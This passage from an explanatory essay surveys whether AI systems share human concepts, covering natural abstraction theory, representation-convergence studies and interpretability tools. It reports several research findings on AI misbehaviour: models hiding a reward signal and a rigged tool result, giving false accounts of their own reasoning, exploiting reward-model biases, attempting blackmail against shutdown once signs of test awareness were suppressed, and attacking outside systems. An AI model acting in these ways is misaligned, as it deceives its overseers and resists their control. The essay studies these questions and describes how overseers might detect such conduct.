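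A more serious gap would remain even after they had found it. Proving that *A* is a function of *B* shows that *B* contains enough information to determine *A*, but not that *A* is easy to extract. For example, the product of two prime numbers determines both primes, but if they are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover them with ordinary computers. Chan, Lang and Jenner make the point with a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to carry out and infeasible to undo. An AI's internal state could contain a human concept in this sense while no inspector could find it. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to deal with how systems encode their abstractions, but the 2025 theorem is still only about information.

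The later paper does answer another of the criticisms. Earlier results described only the information that survives over an infinite distance, which excludes most of the concepts people care about, such as how fast a particular gear is turning. Natural latents apply to finite parts of the world, with explicit limits on the error.

In 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner also found no theorem showing that learners will converge, that natural abstractions form a discrete set, or that they are low-dimensional. Natural latents do not fill these gaps. For example, if a gear's rotation speed and temperature together form a natural latent, so do their sum and difference, which carry the same information. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the pair people use. Wentworth himself regards the hypothesis as an empirical claim. Few people are working on the theory. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an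 entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

It is also unclear how many human concepts meet the two conditions. Temperature does, but marriage meets them much less clearly. If a couple have had both a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may hold that they were never married, while a lawyer will say that they were. Both know the same facts about the couple, and those facts do not determine which concept to use. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones. Competing schools of scientists can each have a useful theory of the same phenomenon. An AI might therefore have excellent concepts that differ from ours.

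### Would a better predictor need our concepts?

A system with enough computing power might not need summaries such as "tree" or "vote". It could model everything with quantum field theory, which describes matter as disturbances in fields that fill space, and predict what a forest or a parliament would do.

Wentworth's answer, in the earlier essay *Alignment By Default*, is that a low-level physical model has to pass around massive amounts of information, and real systems will not have the capacity for this any time soon. The defender in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argues that reasoning at the lower level is correct but takes a lot of computation, and that reasoning correctly with little computation relies on natural abstractions.

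The argument that finer descriptions take too much computation is convincing against a complete quantum simulation but weaker against variables only somewhat finer than ours. A human weather forecaster thinks about cold fronts, but a conventional computer model of the atmosphere calculates pressure, wind, temperature and humidity at many points on a grid and has no separate variable for a front. Such models are practical to run and very useful. People can find the fronts in the output only because they already know what to look for and the grid uses quantities they understand.

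The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which a better predictor seems to violate. But the proof that *A* is a function of *B* still works within Bob's own model, as long as his latent mediates and he too expects both parts to give the same value of *A*. For example, Bob may predict the movements of individual molecules far better than Alice can, but if he still expects two chunks of gas to have the same temperature, then the temperature is a function of his finer variables.

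The guarantee fails if Bob has discovered that the two parts do not really agree. For example, doctors might believe that two blood tests detect the same disease because the results have always matched. A system with more data might find that the tests detect two different diseases that usually occur together. The doctors' single disease would then no longer be a redundant variable in the system's model. People would have reason to change their concept, and they could probably learn the new one. But if a system made many such corrections at once, people's concepts might lag far behind the system's.

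### Would agreement among machines include people?

Even if capable AI systems converged on one set of concepts, people might not share it. Today's models learn from text and images that people made or selected, so the similarities researchers have measured between models could come from this shared material as well as from the structure of the world.

Wentworth and Lorell are encouraged by how children learn words. A child needs only a handful of examples, so it must have mostly narrowed down what a word might refer to before hearing it. This is good evidence that people divide up the world in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about other minds, since the child and the adults around it have the same kind of brain. Chan, Lang and Jenner treat similarities between humans as only weak support for the general claim.

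Chan, Lang and Jenner qualify the claim that general-purpose learners can all acquire the same abstractions, because larger systems may be able to track things in more detail than human cognition can handle. If so, people might share a system's broad concepts but miss the finer ones on which some of its decisions depended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, expects the overlap between human and AI concepts to vary with the subject. In a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he writes that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI might have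 nothing corresponding to effort, and might instead classify problems by how easily each of seven methods solves them. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI will use fundamentally alien concepts where it matters. If so, Wentworth thinks most technical hopes for alignment would fail.

Yudkowsky's ordering fits the mathematics fairly well. Electrons leave evidence in many places that people and machines can both observe, as redundancy requires. What people find hard also leaves evidence, in hesitations, mistakes and the length of textbooks, so a system that had to predict people would have reason to represent it. But the system might not use the same concept when it assessed its own work.

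## How closely do the representations of today's models match one another and ours?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world leads capable learners to the same concepts. If this is true, the effect should already be measurable in current models. Researchers have looked for it by comparing models with one another and with people. Models that match one another closely may not match people closely, and vice versa. Either kind of match could also fail on inputs unlike those the models learned from.

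### How to compare two representations

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items and check whether the relations among the items are similar in each. They can't compare the networks number by number, because one may use 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096, and even if the lists were equally long, the tenth number in one would have no connection with the tenth in the other. For each pair of items, they multiply a network's two lists of activations entry by entry and add up the results. If the lists have first been scaled to the same magnitude, a high total means that the network represents the two items similarly. The table of totals for all pairs is the network's similarity matrix.

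Suppose three networks process pictures of an apple, a banana, a ball and a boomerang, with these similarities:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, banana | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ball, boomerang | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| apple, ball | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| banana, boomerang | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| apple, boomerang | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| banana, ball | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Networks A and B group fruit with fruit and things people throw with each other. Network C groups the objects by shape. Nearest-neighbour overlap captures this difference. For each item *i*, it takes the set *N*(*i*) of the *k* most similar items in each network, and works out what fraction the two networks share:

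overlap of A and B = the average over all items of |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*.

With *k* = 1, the overlap is 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C, compared with an average of one in three by chance. The measure ignores how close the neighbours are, so A and B get a perfect score even though the apple and banana are much closer together in A. With *k* = 3, any two networks would score 1, because each object has only three possible neighbours. An overlap score therefore means little unless we know both *k* and the number of objects.

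Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole similarity matrices, so it depends on the similarities between all the items, including those that are far apart. It adjusts each matrix so that every row and column averages zero, then measures how close the two matrices are to being proportional.

### Do models agree with one another?

In the best-known paper arguing that models' representations are becoming more alike, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. They compared 78 image models and found that the models that could solve more visual tasks had representations more similar to one another.

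Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the image models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. At 0.16, a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference.

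They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations will work for many tasks than for one, and a larger model is more likely to find the best of them. Networks also tend towards simple solutions. For an idealised world, they give a mathematical argument about a network that learns to tell whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together in time. The best representation *f* for this task satisfies

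similarity of *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] + a constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of the two occurring close together. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, so both kinds of network end up with the same similarities. Real pictures and captions do not correspond so neatly. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech.

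In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual way of making these comparisons can make larger models look more alike than they are. Wider networks represent each item with more numbers, which raises CKA even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

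Networks A and C show why a baseline is necessary. Their CKA is 0.53, which looks like moderate agreement, but matching up the four objects at random would give 0.56 on average. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, find the best match between layers again, and repeat this many times. If *τ* is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, a raw score *s* becomes

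(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if *s* is below *τ*.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures and captions. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the models improved, they increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. The team called this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are now several generations old.

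Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that 1,024 pictures are too few to test for fine detail. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of such a set, and two models may agree on them only because nothing closer is available. In a larger set, an image model may match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with others that mention the same type of car. When Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items but searched for each item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

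When the team instead kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the set, the overlap between image and language models remained stable as the set grew. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference, because longer captions stopped improving the match at between 100 and 250 words. The team also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer matched image models more closely.

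Researchers still disagree about what models share beyond small neighbourhoods. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, covers the whole set and depends on exact distances. To separate these two properties, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. Networks A and B have the same tree, which links apple to banana, ball to boomerang, and apple to ball. They found that stronger models generally shared more of these links, but the trend flattened when the lengths also had to match. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and across the whole set.

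Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the models shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. But they also question the recalibration. When they compared fixed layers instead of taking the best match over all layers, the relation between CKA and language model size kept its direction after the correction. They consider convergence in the overall layout an open question.

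*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging towards. "Overwhelming" is fair if it refers to agreement on broad categories. The evidence that image and language models share a detailed layout is much weaker, and using one model to interpret another would often require those details.

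### Translating between models

Similarity scores can also be high when the matching patterns in two models' activations have no effect on what either model does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation, and recommends studying what representations do in a task.

Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. The combined network still performed well, even though one network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. The later layers could evidently use what the other network's early layers produced.

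Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between models without any matching examples. They worked with embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search for passages with similar meanings. They gave their translator, vec2vec, a million passages in one model's format and a million different passages in another's, with no indication of which lists had related meanings.

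The translator converts each model's lists into a common format, and from there into the format of either model. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated lists from real ones, while the translator learns to produce lists that the second network mistakes for real ones. A list translated into the other model's format and back must also end up close to the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between passages. In a test with one pair of models, dropping either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

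Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by translating a passage's list and checking whether the closest of 8,192 real lists belonged to the same passage. It did in 82 to 100 per cent of cases when the two embedding models were built on different base models. Without translation, the figure was close to zero. The team also used translated lists to reconstruct the content of 50 corporate emails, and used a language model to judge the results. For some pairs of embedding models, the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of the emails.

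This result is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that people who could interpret one model's representations could partly interpret another's. But a mapping between two models only helps people if they can already interpret one of them. The result is also weaker evidence about a model that learned to act in the world by trial and error, because these embedding models all do the same job and learned from human text.

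### Do models agree with people?

To compare a model with people, researchers need a task that both can do. In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains how the third object affects the choice. A tomato and milk may go together as food if the third object is a table, but milk may pair better with wine if the third object is wine. By varying the combinations, researchers can learn which properties people use to group objects. The resulting THINGS database contains 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

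The two most similar objects in a model's similarity matrix form the pair, and the remaining object is the model's choice of odd one out. Given the apple, banana and ball, networks A and B pick the ball and network C picks the banana.

No model can match every human choice, because people disagree. To measure this disagreement, researchers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A model that matched 60 per cent of human choices would therefore be close to the limit.

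Even a high score would not establish that a model chooses for the same reasons as people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares the properties that people and image networks use to make their choices. Many of the properties the networks used made sense to people, but the networks relied mainly on how objects looked, while people relied mainly on what the objects were. Given a tomato, a cherry and a spanner, both approaches pick the spanner as the odd one out. Given a tomato, a banana and a red ball, a network that went by colour and shape would pick the banana, while most people would probably pick the ball. A test made up mostly of triplets like the first would hide this difference.

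Language models can do the task in words. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that similarities inferred from GPT-3's choices accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in those inferred from human choices, and 69 per cent of the variance in people's direct ratings of pairs. That is a close match for such an early model, but the paper also reports that the models' concepts were less coherent than people's. Ratings of pairs of objects by another language model, Flan-XXL, did not reliably separate living things from non-living ones. An overseer who inferred a model's concepts from one kind of question might therefore be wrong about how it would answer another.

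Agreement can also appear without human similarity judgments. Huh and colleagues worked out relations among colours from how often they occur together in images, and compared these with the relations language models learn from text. Both roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. But colour is a favourable case, because cameras and displays are designed around human vision.

### Does the agreement survive unusual inputs?

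Agreement on ordinary pictures and text is most useful to an overseer if it holds for other kinds of input. Jha and colleagues tested this by training vec2vec on search questions and passages from Wikipedia, then applying it to tweets and hospital records. For embedding models built on different base models, it picked the right tweet out of 800 in 53 to 100 per cent of cases, but the right hospital record out of 8,192 in 1 to 60 per cent.

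The team describes the translator as robust to such inputs, and its translations did keep some meaning. In the worst case, the correct record still ranked about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th by chance. The translations also preserved information about diseases that the training passages never mentioned. Hospital records may just be harder to tell apart than Wikipedia passages. But an overseer would need translations that stayed correct in detail, and these results show that a translator can work almost perfectly on familiar material and lose most of its precision elsewhere.

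Translation was also less reliable between text models and CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. Even on ordinary text, accuracy ranged from zero to 72 per cent, depending on the pair of models and the direction of translation.

Adversarial examples, the slightly altered images discussed earlier, are an older case of networks disagreeing with people. In an ordinary photograph, the patterns people can see and those only the network detects usually indicate the same label, so a network can rely on both and still give the same answers as people. The difference appears only when someone alters the image so that the two kinds of pattern conflict.

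Another network could learn the same patterns, invisible to people, from the same photographs. The two networks would then match each other but not people, so a high similarity score between them would not show that either one represents images as people do.

### How much of the agreement comes from shared human data?

Image models and language models both learn largely from the internet, so Koepke and colleagues expect them to agree on broad categories.

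The comparisons by Huh and colleagues provide some evidence that learning from human descriptions makes image models more similar to language models. CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, matched language models more closely than other image models did, and the match weakened after further training to classify images. But image models that learned without captions also matched language models better than chance, so captions can't fully explain the match. The rest may come from the structure of the world or from what people find worth photographing and writing about.

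Shared data does not guarantee full agreement either. Shi and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical model of two learners with different training objectives. With enough data, both learners ranked pairs of items by closeness in the same order, but the distances themselves differed. Several predictions of the theory failed on real networks that did not meet its assumptions, so it offers only one possible reason why real models share neighbours but not distances. To separate the effect of human data from that of the world, researchers would have to train similar models while varying how much their data overlapped and how much of it people had selected.

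Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system with one narrow purpose might do better with shortcuts that have little connection to a general model of reality.

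The choice of test items favours human concepts too. Every object in THINGS has a common English name, and the comparisons between image and language models use pictures that people can caption. A model could match people on all of these items and still use many distinctions that have no name. Researchers have to start from the model's activations, instead of a list of human categories, to find these distinctions.

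## What has been found inside language models, and what do the methods miss?

### One addition, followed through a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, can add 36 and 59, but not by the method schools teach. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic broke the model's activations into features and estimated how strongly each feature affected later ones. They found two parallel paths. One used the rough sizes of the numbers and pointed to a total around 92. The other used only the last digits. In that path, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 made answers ending in 5 more likely. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

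When the team asked the model how it had reached its answer, the explanation it gave was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one and then added the tens. The model had learned to explain addition as people do, but it had learned to do addition separately, and nothing had forced the explanation to match the method it used.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a related method in three other models, which they describe in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). These models represent whole numbers along a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* sits at an angle of

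360° × *n* / *T*,

so the position repeats every *T* numbers. The periods that mattered were 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding two numbers then becomes a matter of adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, which makes the last digit much harder to get wrong.

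This way of adding is unfamiliar, but it uses only concepts that people already have, and anyone can check it with a protractor. The example also shows why researchers need to look inside a model, since the model's explanation of its own calculation was wrong.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool for looking inside is a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the difference between singular and plural subjects. She runs several thousand sentences through the model, records the activations *z* at one layer, and labels each sentence herself. A program then looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

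*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ + *b*

is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If this score also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information.

A probe can find only the concept the researcher had in mind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that even when a probe finds that concept, it may be recovering information that the model encodes but does not use. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations along the direction *w* and see whether the model starts writing "are" instead of "is".

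Researchers could start without a list of concepts by looking at individual units, or neurons. But many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations.

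A network with two neurons can store three features in this way. Each feature is represented by one of three arrows drawn from a point, 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation measured along the three arrows is 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero recovers the first feature exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

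A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a small separate network that reads a model's activations and works in two steps. The first converts an activation *z* into a much longer list of feature strengths, setting any negative ones to zero:

*f* = max(0, *Wz* + *c*).

The second rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction *d* for each feature, multiplied by its strength:

*ẑ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*.

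Training adjusts both steps to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many features, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and proposes a label for it.

These tools have found features for cities, grammatical roles, programming errors and much else, but they miss a good deal. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the largest with about 34 million features. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations (a measure of how much the activations differ from their average), leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.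 The remainder might be noise, familiar concepts that the autoencoders failed to separate, or distinctions that people don't make.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different starting weights. They found that only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. A strange feature that appears in only one run may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

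A feature can have a convincing label and still reveal little about what the model has learned or how it computes. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on small formal languages, in which some features matched an understandable property of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. Sparse autoencoders can produce features that score well on common measures of interpretability even when the network has random weights and has learned nothing. People are good at seeing a theme in a handful of examples, and some themes are already present in the text before the network processes it.

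### Turning activations into descriptions

Labelling each feature separately gives a reader a list of disconnected words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a system to describe an activation in ordinary prose. The system consists of two modified copies of the model under study, called the verbaliser and the reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate estimate.

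The team measures success as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The two copies are first trained on summaries of the text before each activation, which usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the systems in the study.

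A description could score well without meaning what it appears to mean. The two copies could develop a private code, for example by encoding information in the order of the bullet points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

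The descriptions can also reveal what a model is responding to when its answer does not. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The team then edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made Opus 4.6 much more likely to give an odd number. The edit did not mention any particular answer, which suggests that the description had captured something the model used to choose one.

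In another test, the team gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem.

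The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But the team could check only claims about the input text, because there is no similar record of what the model was thinking.

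A score of 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence of translation than it looks. The verbaliser has to write something, so if an activation contained a distinction with no human equivalent, it would presumably use the nearest words available. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model and might supply the rest from its own associations. A reader would then see a fluent description and a good score but miss the distinction. The unexplained 20 to 40 per cent is not necessarily alien, since some of it could be familiar detail that did not fit into a few paragraphs.

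The method does have an advantage over sparse autoencoders when nobody knows what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI agent to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. One supposed bias was in favour of chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a scoring system, the human concept that connected the model's odd behaviours. The method's natural language descriptions sometimes mentioned that concept, and agents that used them were more likely to find the cause of the behaviours.

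### How much can a model put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues ask which activations could lead the model to say a particular word. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

To build the table for a middle layer *ℓ*, the researchers work out how slightly changing the activations there would change the activations in the final layer, at the current word and at later ones. They average the result over positions in the text and over 1,000 passages:

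*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ,

where *h* stands for the activations at each layer. The averaging matters because a change might lead to a word in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage. The researchers want directions that dispose the model to say the word in general. Multiplying by the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores gives one direction for every entry in its vocabulary. These entries, called tokens, are words or parts of words.

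The lens can then list the words an activation is disposed to produce, even if the model does not write them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps redirected the answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. The model had evidently used an intermediate concept that has an ordinary English name.

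The same is true of some longer calculations. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. In other tests with small numbers, swapping number words often failed to change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the part of its activity that the lens can read, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for their names. The helix would be one such form, since a number stored as a set of angles need not match the direction for any single word.

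The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that they can build from a small number of these word directions. In the layers where J-space was most useful, about 25 directions were typically active at once. J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, after subtracting the share that random directions would explain. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read remained detectable at any point.

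This small part has a disproportionate effect on what a model can report. The team split the model's full representation of a concept into a part inside J-space, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They used each part to try to change which item the model said it was thinking of. The part inside J-space moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. When the team also stopped the remainder from altering J-space at later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

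The experiments point to ordinary explanations for the 90 per cent of a model's activity that might seem alien. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It was still using the information that the passage was in Spanish, through a route that did not depend on the word "Spanish" in J-space.

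Another experiment used text broken into lines of roughly equal length. The model could continue the text and break the next line in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and trying to change numbers there made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Changing those numbers changed the answer. Line length is a familiar concept whether or not the model has put it into a form it can report.

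Blocking the most active J-space directions had a similarly uneven effect. The model could still classify the sentiment of a sentence and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero under the strongest blocking. Blocking harmed its performance on mathematics problems less when it wrote out the steps. Sparse autoencoder features outside J-space mostly related to syntax and other low-level processing. People also apply grammatical rules they cannot state, yet linguists have described many of them.

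The figure of 10 per cent therefore measures how much activity is ready to become words, while the score of 0.6 to 0.8 for natural language autoencoders measures how much of an activation a second model can predict from a description. The two figures are compatible because a description such as "the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet" may allow the second model to predict a lot of bookkeeping that isn't in the description. Neither figure estimates how many of a model's concepts people could understand.

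J-space can still matter for safety. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 the means to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers suppressed the directions for such words. Gurnee and colleagues do not think watching J-space would catch every dangerous plan, because well-practised behaviour might bypass it and a plan's central concept might have no single-word name.

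Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model. The lens's output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in later layers it sometimes gives lists of words that make no sense to the researchers. They do not know whether these lists reflect noise, concepts without single-word names, or real content they have failed to recognise.

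### Finding a concept without understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers keep finding human concepts partly because they look for them. Probes start with human labels, as do methods that compare a model's activations on honest and dishonest answers, or on polite and rude ones. Sparse autoencoders start without labels, but researchers often judge the results by whether a person can name the features. Researchers therefore can't infer much about how common unfamiliar concepts are from finding mostly familiar ones.

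The bias toward human concepts is real, and it also affects the newer tools, because the Jacobian lens reads activations through a vocabulary and the verbaliser has to write prose. But this bias is not evidence that the tools have missed anything, and making the case for alien concepts requires finding one.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for an internal structure with three properties. It should appear reliably in a defined range of contexts. Changing it should have specific, repeatable effects on what the model does. And attempts to say what it represents should give poor or unstable answers, even though the structure is stable.

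Researchers can already test the first two. They would compare the intervention with changes of the same size in random directions, since almost any large disturbance will alter a model's output. They would also use one set of data to find the structure and another to test it, because a search through millions of features will turn up some striking effects by luck. One way to express the result is as a Bayes factor,

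*P*(data | the structure has a specific effect) / *P*(data | only general disturbance),

where a value well above 1 favours a specific effect.

The third property is much harder to establish. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a false promise in a conversation, to a musical phrase that leads towards one chord but lands on another, and to a late step in a computer program that changes its result. "Violated expectation" is an obvious label. Researchers could test it by checking whether it predicts when the feature is active on new examples. If the feature did not respond to surprise endings in novels but did respond to some proofs in which nothing is surprising, the label would have failed, but someone might later find a better one. Researchers can therefore show only that every label tried so far has failed.

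A feature might also be hard to label because it combines unrelated concepts. If a sparse autoencoder merged a feature for tax law with one for birdsong, the result could be stable throughout an experiment and have repeatable effects, but no single label would fit. Researchers could label each part after splitting it in two. A serious candidate for a non-human concept would have to reappear in newly trained autoencoders and, preferably, under a different method. Researchers should also try to teach it to people through examples.

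So far nobody appears to have published a feature that meets all these conditions. Pierucci and colleagues discuss real incidents in which Claude models attacked outside systems, but they caution against treating the incidents as evidence of an alien concept. The unreadable word lists that Gurnee and colleagues found at most suggest where to look for one. They have not studied these lists systematically, and the lists have not yet met even the condition of being stable.

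### Are networks easier to understand than they look?

The history of failed labels can also support the opposite conclusion, that neural networks may be far easier to understand than most researchers have assumed. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, made this claim in October 2026. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he helped develop the standard account of superposition and now thinks it is wrong. He blames early tools, models that were too small or poorly designed, and a habit of expecting each neuron to stand for a noun.

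Cammarata's main example is the neuron that responds to cats and cars. When he re-examined it with better tools, he concluded that it detects V-shaped things. On this view, the neuron had always responded to one concept rather than two, and researchers missed it because they sorted the images by the objects in them. He now thinks of neurons less as detectors and more as gates, which let some information through to other parts of the network and block other information.

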